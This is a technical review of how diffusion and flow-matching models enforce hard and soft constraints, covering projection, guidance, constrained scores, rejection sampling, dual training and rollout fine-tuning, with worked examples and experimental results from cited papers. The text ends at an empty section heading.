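# Hard and soft enforcement of constraints in diffusion models

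## How diffusion models generate, and what it means to enforce a constraint

A diffusion model generates a sample, such as an image, a molecule, a robot's path or a state of the atmosphere, by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. It learns from examples, and a good one produces new samples that look as if they came from the same source. In science and engineering, samples often must also obey rules. For example, the charges on the atoms of a neutral molecule must add up to zero, a planned path must not run through a wall, and an incompressible fluid must flow out of every small volume as fast as it flows in. Standard training rewards resemblance to the examples and has no term for such rules, so researchers have developed many ways to enforce them. These methods differ in how firm a guarantee they give and in their side effects on the samples.

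### From noise to sample

Training starts with a process that runs from data to noise. Take a clean sample x₀, which is just a long list of numbers (pixel values, say, or coordinates). Shrink it slightly, add a little Gaussian noise, and repeat. Gaussian noise on top of Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, so the first t steps collapse into a single formula, which Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, derive in essentially this form:

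xₜ = aₜ·x₀ + √(1 − aₜ²)·ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, and aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, so almost nothing of x₀ is left by the last step.

The denoiser D is a neural network that estimates x₀ from xₜ. Training adds noise to a clean example by the formula and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of its estimate. The estimate that minimizes expected squared error is D(xₜ) = E[x₀ | xₜ], the mean of all the clean samples that could have produced xₜ, weighted by their probability given xₜ. This mean is called the clean estimate, and it is available at every step. It may not resemble any of the samples it averages. At high noise, the clean estimate of an image is a blur, as Lai and colleagues point out. If half the plausible paths pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, the clean estimate runs through the pillar.

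The same network also supplies the score, ∇log p(xₜ), which is the gradient of the log-probability of noisy data. It points in the direction in which probability rises fastest. Tweedie's formula, a classical identity, links the two:

∇log p(xₜ) = (aₜ·D(xₜ) − xₜ) / (1 − aₜ²)

So the score points from the noisy sample toward a scaled copy of the clean estimate, and for a given distance between the two, its magnitude grows as the noise level falls.

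Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler starts with pure noise, estimates the clean sample, moves part of the way toward that estimate, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats at the next lower noise level. Early steps settle the overall layout and late steps fill in detail. The original method, DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model), typically needs about 1,000 steps with one pass through the network in each, so anything that multiplies the work per step adds a lot of computation.

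Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, trains a network to predict a velocity at every point and time. Following these velocities turns noise into data, so sampling means solving an ordinary differential equation. Several constraint methods work for both diffusion and flow matching models.

### Rules as sets

A constraint defines the feasible set C, which contains all acceptable outputs. Jeon, Muehlebach and Tao (2026), in *Efficient Diffusion Models under Nonconvex Equality and Inequality Constraints via Landing*, write it in the standard way, as all x with h(x) = 0 and g(x) ≤ 0. An equality constraint, h(x) = 0, such as requiring charges to sum to zero, leaves a surface with no thickness. An inequality constraint, g(x) ≤ 0, such as requiring all positions to be at least ten centimetres from a wall, usually leaves a region with some volume. A sampler whose outputs spread continuously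 over the whole space can land in such a region by chance, but has probability zero of landing exactly on a surface. For equalities, the feasibility rate (the share of samples that satisfy the constraint) therefore means little without a stated tolerance.

The shape of the feasible set also matters for projection, which replaces a point with the nearest feasible one. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Every point outside a closed convex set has exactly one nearest point in the set, so projection is well defined. The free floor around a round pillar is not convex. The point at the pillar's centre is equally far from every point on its rim, so it has no unique projection. Jeon and colleagues list this among the reasons to avoid projection on non-convex sets, along with numerical solvers that fail to converge.

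Some rules have no usable formula. *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models* (2026) notes that practical constraints are often available only through a loss function that scores violations. *Integration Matters* (2026) deals with a setting with even less information, where one can observe that a sample failed but cannot write down the set of valid samples.

It also matters whether a rule applies to each sample or to an average. Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, start with the average form. They seek the distribution q closest to the model's own, subject to E[g(x)] ≤ 0 for x drawn from q. Samples that satisfy the rule with room to spare can then offset samples that break it. To rule out every violation, they replace g with its positive part and require E[max(g(x), 0)] ≤ 0. Since max(g(x),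 0) is never negative, its average can be zero only if it is zero with probability one. The distinction is easy to overlook in practice. *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2026) counts a target such as "molecular weight at least 350" among its expectation-based constraints, and a batch of molecules can meet such a target on average while many fall short.

### Four ways to make samples obey

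The simplest approach is data-only exclusion, which means training on valid examples and relying on the model not to produce invalid ones. It doesn't guarantee that any single sample is valid, but there is a theoretical case for it. *Softly Constrained Denoisers for Diffusion Models Applied to Partial Differential Equations* (2025) calls a generative method biased if it fails to converge to the data distribution even under optimal conditions. Standard diffusion training is unbiased by that definition, so a perfect model of data that obey a rule would also obey it. Real networks make errors, and for equality constraints any error takes the sample off the surface where the constraint holds. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, ran experiments on five image datasets with a brightness constraint and on three scientific applications.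 They found that standard generative models almost surely violate linear equalities, even ones as simple as a fixed sum. Inequalities are easier to satisfy because a small error matters only near the boundary.

Soft enforcement can be applied during training, as a penalty in the loss for violating an equation. It can also be applied through conditioning, where an extra input specifies the property the user wants, or during sampling through guidance, where the sampler adds the gradient of a penalty or classifier to its usual updates. All three methods can lower the probability of a violation, but none reduces it to zero. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, call guidance methods "probabilistic incentives", and *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation*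 (2025) makes the same criticism of conditioning.

Hard enforcement by representation describes the output in a form that cannot express an invalid one. If a quantity must be positive, the model can generate its logarithm. If three proportions must sum to one, it can generate three positive numbers and divide each by their total. A subtler version changes the noising process so that even the noisy states satisfy the constraint. *Physics-Constrained Diffusion Model for Synthesis of 3D Turbulent Data* (2026) does this for rotating turbulence, and its samples satisfy the imposed constraints strictly. The guarantee holds for every sample, up to rounding error, however badly the network has learned. But Jeon and colleagues warn that finding a suitable representation takes domain knowledge and may be hard for complicated mixtures of equalities and inequalities, and that the representation may make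 the score harder to learn.

Hard enforcement by sampling leaves the description unchanged and corrects samples during generation so that the finished sample lies in C. The usual method is to project the sample onto C, either once at the end or after every step, as in projected diffusion models. Gadginmath and colleagues use small pushes instead. They define a tube that starts wide enough to contain the initial noise and narrows until it coincides with C at the last step. At each step, a small optimisation problem finds the weakest push that keeps the sample inside the tube. They prove that the final sample lies in C for any closed C, convex or not, and report 100% satisfaction in all their experiments. The proof covers the discrete steps that a computer takes, and it depends on each push being chosen after that step's random noise is drawn. A controller that used only the current state could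 not in general give the same guarantee.

Any claim of zero violation assumes that the optimisation at each step has a solution, that the solver finds it, and that the formula for C expresses the rule people care about.

The literature uses terms for constraints loosely. *HardFlow* (2025) defines a hard constraint as a condition that a sample must satisfy to count as valid. This definition describes the rule, not how to enforce it, and many researchers pursue hard rules with soft methods. The review *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) covers both penalty terms in the loss and constraints built into the diffusion dynamics under the heading of embedded physical constraints. Readers can therefore infer little about what a method guarantees from a label such as "physics-constrained".

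### Reasons for explicit enforcement, and reasons against

The simplest argument for hard enforcement is that some failures are unacceptable even when they are rare. If a robot's planner produces ten paths a second and 99.9% of them are free of collisions, it still produces a path with a collision every hundred seconds on average. Gadginmath and colleagues conclude that soft methods are unsuitable for hardware where failure is not allowed.

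Scarce data are another reason to build a constraint into the learning process. A model that has to infer from examples that charges sum to zero uses some of its data to learn a fact that could be written in one line of algebra. Li and colleagues argue that enforcing a constraint during learning can improve both generalisation and data efficiency, compared with repairing the output afterwards.

Other rules are absent from the training data. Zhang and colleagues give an already trained planner new and moving obstacles to avoid. Guo, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, want to sample rare events, such as extreme market movements, that a model faithful to its data will almost never produce. Better training on the same examples cannot help, because the user wants a different distribution from the one the examples came from.

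The most common objection on the other side is bias. *Characterizing and Mitigating Distributional Bias in Physics-Informed Generative Models* (2026) points out that physical constraints specify which states are admissible, but not which of them occur in the data or how often. A method can therefore satisfy a constraint perfectly and still get all the frequencies wrong. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by sampling a two-dimensional Gaussian under the constraint that points stay outside a disc. With projection, the sampling paths mostly stay close to the disc's edge, while two gentler methods spread them out more.

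The timing of projection can also distort samples. Each step of a sampler starts from the current state, so a path that strays from C and returns only at the end spends many steps in places a properly constrained path would never reach. Trupin and Xue (2026), in *Enforcing Constraints in Generative Sampling via Adaptive Correction Scheduling*, call the resulting samples "feasible but wrong". They measure how far each step strays from C and project only after the worst ones, which recovers 71.2% of the benefit of projecting at every step with 75% fewer projections. However, their reference is the path produced by projecting at every step, which may not be the right one. *Integration Matters* warns that repeatedly projecting noisy states can itself distort the denoising trajectory.

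Enforcing a constraint can also require much more computation. *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, which proposes a competing method, reports that an earlier technique, which solves an optimisation problem inside each step, takes 5 to 20 times as much computation as plain sampling. Jeon and colleagues shorten the noising process and replace projection with a corrective drift that takes little computation. They report that sampling takes up to 47 times less computation than with other constrained diffusion models.

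Finally, the formula may be wrong. Engineers often use simplified equations that real measurements do not satisfy exactly. *Softly Constrained Denoisers for Diffusion Models Applied to Partial Differential Equations* cautions that an incorrect constraint can push a model further from the data distribution. A better algorithm could remove the bias and extra computation of particular methods, but a wrong formula is a problem for hard enforcement in general, because the more strictly a method enforces the formula, the more exactly its samples reproduce the error. A soft penalty allows samples to deviate from the formula where the data do.

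### The constrained distribution and its score

To say that a method is biased, one needs to know what the unbiased answer would be. The usual choice is the constrained distribution:

p_C(x) ∝ p(x)·1[x in C]

The bracket equals 1 for feasible x and 0 otherwise, so the formula removes all probability outside C and rescales the rest to sum to one. If one feasible sample was twice as likely as another before, it still is. Of all distributions that assign no probability outside C, this one is closest to p in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance that Zhang and colleagues minimise. Li and colleagues describe the same idea as transforming the distribution instead of the sample. In their two-dimensional illustration, moving the model's most likely point to the nearest point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 produces an improbable point, because the move doesn't take probability into account.

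Under this definition, any errors the model makes inside C remain. If C is a surface, p gives it probability zero, so the rescaling divides by zero. One then has to thicken the surface slightly and take the limit as the thickness goes to zero. The result can depend on how the equation for the surface is written, and the constraint alone does not determine which result is correct. For example, suppose two independent standard normal numbers must be equal. If we require their difference to be nearly zero, their common value is most often near zero. If we instead require their ratio to be nearly one, values near zero are rare.

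A diffusion sampler needs the score of p_C at every noise level. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026), in *Predict-Project-Renoise*, derive it in a few lines. Draw clean samples from p_C and add noise to them as usual. The density of the noisy result is

p_C(xₜ) ∝ ∫ p(xₜ | x₀)·p(x₀) dx₀, with the integral running over C only.

By Bayes' theorem, p(xₜ | x₀)·p(x₀) equals p(x₀ | xₜ)·p(xₜ). The factor p(xₜ) does not involve x₀ and comes out of the integral. What remains inside is the probability that the clean sample lies in C, given the noisy one:

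p_C(xₜ) ∝ p(xₜ)·P(x₀ in C | xₜ)

Take logarithms and then gradients, and the constant of proportionality disappears:

∇log p_C(xₜ) = ∇log p(xₜ) + ∇log P(x₀ in C | xₜ)

The pretrained model already provides the first term on the right. The other term pushes the noisy sample in the direction that most increases its probability of ending up feasible. Guo and colleagues derive the same correction from Doob's h-transform, a standard way of conditioning a random process on where it ends. They prove that if the starting noise is suitably reweighted, the corrected process ends in C with probability one and with the right frequencies.

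The exact recipe for hard constraints is known, but we usually can't compute its extra term. That term requires the probability of C under the whole distribution of clean samples compatible with xₜ, and the denoiser gives only that distribution's mean. Checking whether the mean is feasible doesn't solve the problem, because the answer is yes or no and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. In the pillar example, the mean is also infeasible even when every plausible path is feasible. Methods borrowed from image reconstruction break down too when they treat the constraint as a measurement with very little noise. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe explain that as the assumed noise goes to zero, the gradients become unstable and carry information only right next to the feasible set.

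Guo and colleagues try to learn the term by running the pretrained sampler many times, recording which runs end in C, and training a network to predict the outcome from intermediate states. But the sampler needs the gradient of the log probability, which is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, and a network can predict the probability well while getting this ratio badly wrong. So they also propose training a separate network for the gradient.

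*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that no general shortcut exists if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. The paper studies conditioning on noisy measurements, where an extra term of the same form appears. In its construction, each data point encodes a secret s together with f(s), where f is a one-way function. Generating such points is easy because one can pick s and then compute f(s). Conditioning on an observed value of f(s) requires recovering s, which is as hard as inverting f. Some distributions therefore allow fast ordinary sampling, but no algorithm can sample from them quickly under such a condition. This is a worst case built from cryptography, and constraints from physics or robotics may well be easier to handle. Still, a fast method has to exploit some special structure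 or accept an approximation.

Rejection sampling is still an option: it generates samples without enforcing the constraint and discards those that violate it. The accepted samples follow exactly the model's distribution conditioned on the constraint, and the method is easy to program. If a share ρ of samples is feasible, each success takes 1/ρ attempts on average, which is tolerable when ρ is one in six but impractical when it is one in a million.

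### A worked example with one number

Suppose the model's distribution is the standard normal and the rule is x ≥ 1. Let φ be the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution function, so φ(1) = 0.2420 and Φ(1) = 0.8413. A sample from the model satisfies the rule with probability ρ = 1 − 0.8413 = 0.1587.

The exact answer is the upper tail of the bell curve, rescaled. The integral of x·φ(x) from 1 upward equals φ(1) = 0.2420, and dividing it by the tail's probability, 0.1587, gives a mean of 1.525. Rejection sampling samples this distribution exactly, using about 6.3 draws per accepted sample.

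Clipping at the end is the simplest form of projection, since 1 is the feasible point nearest to any x below 1. Every sample then satisfies the constraint, but 84% of them equal exactly 1, a value that has probability zero under the exact answer. The mean is 0.8413·1 + 0.2420 = 1.083, which is far too low, and the samples lose most of their variety.

For a soft version, multiply the density by exp(−k(1 − x)²/2) wherever x is below 1. Completing the square gives the weight that survives below the boundary:

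W = exp(−k / (2(k + 1))) · Φ(1/√(k + 1)) / √(k + 1)

The weight above the boundary is still 0.1587, so the share of violations is W / (W + 0.1587). At k = 10, W is 0.1184 and the share is 0.1184 / 0.2770, or 43%. At k = 1000, W is 0.0098 and the share is 0.0098 / 0.1685, or 6%.

| Method | Below 1 | Exactly 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditional | 0% | 0% | 1.525 |
| Clipping at the end | 0% | 84% | 1.083 |
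| Soft penalty, k = 10 | 43% | 0% | 1.18 |
| Soft penalty, k = 1000 | 6% | 0% | 1.49 |
| Rule on the average only | 50% | 0% | 1.00 |

The last row shows the distribution closest to the standard normal among those with an average of at least 1. It is the same bell curve shifted right by 1, so half of its samples fall below 1 and break the rule that each sample should satisfy.

The soft penalty fails differently from clipping. It lets some samples violate the rule, but it doesn't change the shape of the density above 1, so the feasible samples have exactly the right relative frequencies. Anyone who can sample from the penalized density and check the rule can therefore get exact samples by discarding the violations, which takes about 1.7 draws per accepted sample for k = 10 and 1.06 for k = 1000. Raising k alone is a poor way to remove violations, because their share is inversely proportional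 to the square root of k, and reducing it to 1% requires k of about 36,000. A steep penalty also requires small steps, since a simple gradient sampler becomes unstable here once its step size exceeds 2/(k + 1), or about 0.002 at k = 1000. However, the violations at k = 1000 are mostly near misses. With a tolerance of 0.1, the violation rate of the same samples drops from 6% to about 0.01%.

In this example one can also write down the troublesome term in the score. Given xₜ, the clean sample is normal with mean aₜ·xₜ and variance 1 − aₜ², so its probability of being feasible is Φ(z) with z = (aₜ·xₜ − 1)/√(1 − aₜ²). The extra push is the gradient of the logarithm of that:

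aₜ/√(1 − aₜ²) · φ(z)/Φ(z)

For a noisy sample at xₜ = 0, the push is about 0.15 early in generation, when aₜ = 0.1, and about 51 near the end, when aₜ = 0.99. At that later point, a sample at xₜ = 2 gets practically no push. The correct sampler pushes every path gently from the start, so few are still on the wrong side of the boundary when the push becomes very strong. Clipping omits the gentle early push, and five in six samples end up exactly on the boundary.

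## Synthetic scenes with a known rule: what a model learns from valid examples alone

Data-only exclusion is the way to handle a constraint that takes the least work, and people often use it without naming it. Developers rely on it when they filter harmful pictures out of an image dataset. The protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 3 also relies on it for much of its chemistry, where some errors remain. Real photographs and molecules obey many rules at once, so it is hard to tell how well a model has learned any one of them. Computer-drawn scenes make this easier to test. The experimenter picks a rule, draws thousands of images that all obey it, trains a model on them and measures how far the model's new images deviate from the rule.

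### Four scenes, each with a loose rule and an exact one

Han, Han and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*. They took the idea from mistakes by large image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, which drew buildings with shadows in the wrong direction and a toy lion whose reflection faced the camera just as the toy did. When they extended the survey to other models, they selected the faulty images by hand, so those images show that such errors happen but not how often.

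To get rates, they drew four simple scenes. In one, a sun shines on a pole, which casts a shadow. The coarse rule is that sun and shadow lie on opposite sides of the pole. The precise rule is that the sun's centre, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow lie on one line. If the sun is a horizontal distance l₁ from the pole and a height h₁ above its top, and the pole has height h₂ and a shadow of length l₂, similar triangles give

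l₁·h₂ = l₂·h₁

The drawing program always puts the sun twice as high as the pole, so h₁ equals h₂, and the shadow is as long as the sun's horizontal distance from the pole. The other scenes show two rectangles in perspective, two touching circles, and a small square above a larger one.

Han and colleagues trained a separate DDPM on each scene, using 4,000 images of the sun scene and 2,000 of each of the others. The models worked directly on the pixels of these 32-by-32 images, so compression could not obscure the rule. Each model then generated 2,000 images. A measuring program enlarged every image, separated the objects by colour, marked the image as invalid if an object was missing, and located points such as the sun's centre and the shadow's tip. The training images matched the precise rules almost perfectly when measured with the same program, so measurement error explains little of the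 scatter in the generated images.

| Scene | Coarse rule | Precise rule | Invalid images | Coarse violations | R² for precise rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole, shadow | Sun and shadow on opposite sides | Sun, pole top and shadow tip on one line | 30.15% | 1 | 0.85 |
| Two rectangles | Nearer one longer | Lengths and distances in fixed proportion | 40.45% | 0 | 0.83 |
| Two circles | Different radii | Radii in the ratio √2 | 41.75% | 0 | 0.57 |
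| Two squares | Lower one larger | Lower one 1.5 times as large | 24.90% | 0 | 0.79 |

R² measures how closely the generated images follow a straight line fitted to the two quantities that the precise rule links. It equals 1 if they all lie on the line. Han and colleagues plotted only the middle 95% of the images, so the fit over all of them is probably somewhat worse.

The models learned the coarse rules very well. Of about 1,400 valid images of the sun scene, one had the sun and the shadow on the same side. None of the roughly 1,190 valid rectangle images broke the coarse rule, so a true violation rate above 0.25% is unlikely. The circles are weaker evidence, because two circles drawn at random would almost never have exactly equal radii. Han and colleagues' explanation is that breaking a coarse rule would require a kind of scene absent from the training data, and diffusion models rarely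 extrapolate that far.

The invalid images are a worse result than the coarse violations suggest. Every training image contained all its objects, but in a quarter to two fifths of the generated images, the program could not find every object. It may have missed some because their colour was outside the expected range, but a user who needs a complete scene would count most of these images as failures.

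The models did poorly on the precise rules. Only 10 of the 2,000 sun images came within 1% of the correct ratio. That standard is strict at this resolution, since one extra pixel lengthens a ten-pixel shadow by 10%. The R² of 0.85 is a fairer summary. Shadows get longer as the sun moves away, but with visible scatter. The ten compliant images were not copies of training images, so the model can produce correct new scenes, but not reliably.

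Han and colleagues then tried the usual remedies on the sun scene. Training for 400 passes through the data instead of 200 raised R² from 0.19 to 0.85, but continuing to 4,000 passes left it at about 0.85. Increasing the dataset from 4,000 images to 20,000 and then 40,000 left the fit almost unchanged. They also replaced the 14-million-parameter U-Net with transformers of up to 130 million parameters, and doubled the width and height of the images. Neither change helped much, and one of the transformers did slightly worse.

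The standard quality score for generated images, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), can miss errors of this kind because it compares only the means and covariances of image features. Han and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of numbers instead of images. Half the true data cluster around (1, 1) and half around (−1, −1), with unit variance in each direction. A single Gaussian centred at (0, 0), with variances of 2 and a covariance of 1, has the same mean and covariance. Its FID is therefore zero, even though its most likely point falls in the gap between the clusters.

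### A proof of constant error and the assumption behind it

Han and colleagues also prove that a certain kind of network cannot learn a precise rule. They model an image as a row of patches. The first patch is ζ·u and the second is (1 − ζ)·v, where u and v are fixed, perpendicular unit vectors and ζ is a random number. The hidden rule is that the lengths of these two patches add up to 1.

A perfect denoiser would respect this rule at every noise level. In the first patch, its clean estimate contains the average value of ζ given the noisy image, and in the second, one minus that average. Let ψ(xₜ) be the corresponding sum in a trained network, measured in the units of the score. The correct value is aₜ/(1 − aₜ²), so the error is

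E[(ψ(xₜ) − aₜ/(1 − aₜ²))²]

The theorem covers a two-layer network with a polynomial activation function, trained by gradient descent on the denoising loss until the gradient is zero. If the patches have many more dimensions than the network has neurons per patch, the error stays above a positive constant. For the simplest network, with one linear neuron per patch and small random starting weights, Han and colleagues show that it finds both directions u and v but not the relation between them. The sum it produces is wrong on average and varies from one noisy image to the next.

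The theorem depends heavily on a further assumption, that each patch has its own neurons and these receive no other patch as input. The noise in the two patches is independent, so if one set of neurons estimates ζ and another estimates 1 − ζ, their errors are independent too, and the two estimates will not always sum to 1. A network that takes in both patches could estimate ζ once and use it for both, and U-Nets and transformers do combine distant parts of an image. The theorem therefore covers a network that could not have expressed the rule, so I would not attribute the failure to the denoising objective itself, as Han and colleagues do.

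 The plateau in the experiments is better evidence, since it appeared in networks without this handicap.

### Sums, traffic and larger datasets

Models trained in the ordinary way predictably fail to satisfy exact equalities, because a continuous output almost never lands exactly on the surface where the equality holds. Li and colleagues saw this failure in their tests of variational autoencoders, diffusion models and graph neural networks. The result does not show how large the errors are, and some may be harmless. But Li and colleagues cite chemists who found predicted atomic charges useless for later calculations because the charges did not add up to zero.

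Collisions are different, because the valid scenes fill a region with volume and a good model could in principle stay inside it. *Integration Matters*, the July 2026 paper on fine-tuning, credits *Don't be so Negative! Score-based Generative Modeling with Oracle-assisted Guidance* (Naderiparizi, Liang and colleagues, 2024) with the finding that a larger dataset does not by itself eliminate violations. The 2024 paper argues that a large network can memorise its training examples, and copies of valid examples are valid. Training on a lot of data, or restricting the network, makes it generalise instead, and a model that generalises also gives some probability to invalid outputs.

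In a first version of the work, under the same title, Naderiparizi, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 1,000 points spread over alternate squares of a checkerboard. When trained for long enough, the model put almost no points on the wrong squares, but it did so by overfitting the training data. When training stopped before the fit to held-out data got worse, some points still landed on the wrong squares.

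The rates on realistic tasks are much higher. In the same experiments, a model that places vehicles on a road map produced a collision or an off-road vehicle in 29.3% of scenes. In 18.92% of the motions generated by a published model of human motion, a body part went through the floor at some moment. *Integration Matters* reports that a standard diffusion model had an overlap rate of 39.82% even after training on 100,000 simulated scenes of ten balls bouncing in a box. The most direct test of the effect of dataset size alone is still Han and colleagues' tenfold increase, which changed almost nothing.

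These results are consistent with the theory that a perfect model of valid data would produce only valid samples, because the experiments used finite networks. Within the range tested, training on more examples did not bring these networks noticeably closer to that ideal.

### Why the errors persist

Part of the explanation is that the training set contains no invalid examples, so it shows where valid scenes are common but does not mark where scenes become invalid. Two cars slightly apart and two cars slightly overlapping are represented by nearly identical numbers. A network whose output varies smoothly will tend to treat these scenes alike unless something in training separates them.

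The denoising loss barely penalizes small violations of a precise rule, because it averages squared errors over all the numbers in a sample. Suppose the shadow in a 32-by-32 image is one pixel thick and one pixel too long. The mistake affects one pixel in 1,024, so it barely changes the loss even though it breaks the rule. At high noise levels, the noise hides the shadow's exact length, so those training steps provide almost no information about it.

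A further problem arises during sampling. The network is trained on valid examples with noise added, but during sampling it receives states produced by its own earlier steps, and errors in those steps can lead to states that training hardly covered. *Integration Matters* measures this for the bouncing balls. At each noise level, the researchers computed clean estimates from real examples with noise added and from states in actual sampling runs, then scored how badly each estimate broke the rules. At high noise, the scores were similar. At low noise, the estimates from real examples had almost no violations, while those from sampling runs still had many.

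For example, when a little noise is added to a real scene with two balls, the balls stay apart and the denoiser returns them to nearly their true places. But if sampling reaches the same noise level with the balls overlapping, the network gets an input that almost never occurred in training, and the remaining steps can move the balls only slightly.

The mismatch also weakens a common form of soft enforcement, which adds a penalty on the clean estimate to the training loss. The penalty is computed from noisy versions of valid examples, so at low noise it is close to zero and gives the network almost no training signal for repairing an overlap. In the bouncing-ball scenes, fine-tuning with such a penalty lowered the overlap rate only from 39.82% to 29.15%.

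### Training on the model's own failures

One remedy is to add invalid examples. Naderiparizi and colleagues use a checking program to label samples from the trained model as valid or invalid. Much as Guo and colleagues do, they then train a classifier to predict from a noisy sample whether the finished sample will pass the check. The classifier's gradient guides generation, and if the classifier were perfect, this guidance would remove all violations.

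Real classifiers reduce violations but don't eliminate them. In the traffic scenes, violations dropped from 29.3% to 17.2% with one classifier and to 12.2% with a stack of several. A new model trained to imitate the whole stack lowered them to 5.6%. For human motion, the rate fell only from 18.92% to 15.35%. The balance of the classifier's training set also matters. Naderiparizi and colleagues use equal numbers of valid and invalid samples, then reweight them to match their true shares. Without the weights, violations on the checkerboard fell to about 0.03%, but the points also moved away from the edges of the valid squares.

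Precise rules are even harder for a classifier. Han and colleagues trained one to distinguish scenes that follow the rule exactly from scenes that nearly do, and its accuracy on new images was only 60% to 80%. Guidance with such a classifier raised R² from 0.85 to 0.90 for the sun scene and from 0.57 to 0.67 for the circles.

*Integration Matters* addresses the mismatch between training and sampling directly. Its method, IMCD, fine-tunes a pretrained denoiser on complete sampling runs, known as rollouts. It needs a function that is zero for valid samples and positive for invalid ones, with a usable gradient. Training then goes as follows:

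1. Freeze the pretrained denoiser and add a few small trainable parts, including a network that sets the strength of corrections.
2. Start from pure noise and run the sampler with the same sequence of noise levels that it will use later.
3. At every step, take the frozen denoiser's clean estimate and compute the direction in which the violation changes fastest. Give this direction to the adapted denoiser as an extra input, and also use it to correct the denoiser's output. The strength of the correction depends on the current state and is designed to grow as the noise falls.
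4. Measure the violation in the finished sample and pass its gradient back through all the steps to update the trainable parts.
5. Add the ordinary denoising loss on real data, so that the model does not satisfy the rule by producing unrealistic samples.

The total loss is the denoising loss plus κ times the rollout loss. As violations become rare, the rollout loss shrinks, so κ is continually reset to keep the two terms on the same scale.

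The bouncing-ball example shows why the violation rate alone is a poor measure of success. The table compares IMCD with the penalty method and with MPGD, which applies gradient corrections only during sampling. All three use 50 sampling steps. The energy column gives the largest deviation in kinetic energy, which elastic collisions should keep constant.

| Method | Leaving the box | Overlap | Largest jump between frames (×0.1) | Largest energy error (×0.1) |
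|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion model | 6.01% | 39.82% | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty | 6.40% | 29.15% | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| MPGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 8.6 | 29.7 |
| IMCD | 0.01% | 0.01% | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Simulator | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.8 | 0.3 |

MPGD removes every recorded violation, but it makes the balls jitter to keep them apart, and the energy error is about a hundred times the simulator's. IMCD gives the better result for most uses because it keeps the motion close to normal and leaves only one violation in ten thousand.

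The traffic test used recorded vehicle movements at a merging road. The model predicted the next three seconds of motion for all vehicles from one second of data. IMCD cut the off-road rate from 9.03% to 0.30% and collisions from 0.42% to 0.00%, and its predictions were slightly more accurate than the original model's. But the spread among six predictions for the same vehicle fell by about 30%. Some of the lost spread presumably came from off-road paths, but the figures do not show how much of the drop, if any, was a loss of valid alternatives. Sideways speeds remained far above those of real vehicles with both IMCD and the other methods.

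IMCD does not guarantee that an individual sample satisfies the constraints. One of its theorems establishes that the gradient passed back through a rollout is the exact gradient of the rollout loss, so training optimizes the right loss, but this does not ensure that the loss reaches zero. Another result shows that the distribution becomes confined to the feasible set as the noise goes to zero and the correction grows without limit, but a real sampler stops at a small positive noise level after finitely many steps. The measured collision rate of 0.00% therefore describes only one test set.

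### Constraints on averages, and a guarantee for sums

Dual training tackles a different problem. Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, want a model p to stay close to its main data distribution q while also staying within a set distance of other reference distributions qᵢ, such as images of an under-represented group:

minimise KL(q ‖ p) subject to KL(qᵢ ‖ p) ≤ bᵢ for every i

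Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each constraint gets a weight λᵢ, which starts at zero. The algorithm trains the model on the weighted sum of losses, checks the loss on each reference dataset against its limit, raises λᵢ where the loss is too high and lowers it where there is room to spare, and repeats. Khalafi and colleagues prove that the ideal solution is a mixture of the original distributions:

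p = (q + Σλᵢ·qᵢ) / (1 + Σλᵢ)

For trained networks, the distance to this mixture is bounded by terms that depend on the number of denoising steps and the network's errors. When many examples of 4, 5 and 7 were removed from a set of handwritten digits, the constrained model generated these digits more often than an ordinary one, and FID improved from 15.9 to 13.4. On celebrity faces, where men were the minority, FID improved from 19.6 to 11.6.

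Dual training cannot fix a wrong shadow, as the mixture formula shows. If all the datasets contain only valid images, so does the mixture, but the same was true of the original data. Dual training changes how often each kind of image appears and leaves the network's errors within each kind largely unchanged. If every sample from qᵢ is valid, the constraint does limit the invalid share of p to 1 − exp(−bᵢ), which is about 1% for bᵢ = 0.01 and 63% for bᵢ = 1. This bound holds only if the trained model meets the constraint.

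*Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) adjusts the weights during sampling instead of training, so the sampler can react to violations as they occur. In the training-time version it uses for comparison, the weights must be estimated separately for each problem instance.

For linear equalities, a real guarantee is available. Li and colleagues have the network output the mean μ and covariance Σ of a Gaussian, and then condition that Gaussian on the constraint Az = k. The result is again Gaussian, with mean

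μ + ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(k − Aμ)

so one can sample from it exactly. Suppose a model predicts charges of 0.5, −0.2 and −0.1 for three atoms, with independent errors of variance 1, 1 and 2. The charges add up to 0.2 instead of zero. The formula shares out the correction in proportion to the variances, giving 0.45, −0.25 and −0.20, so the least certain charge moves most. Every sample from the conditioned Gaussian satisfies the equation up to rounding error, whether or not the network has learned anything useful. The guarantee depends on the Gaussian form and the linear rule, and it does not carry over to collisions or shadows in pixel images.

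### When valid data are enough

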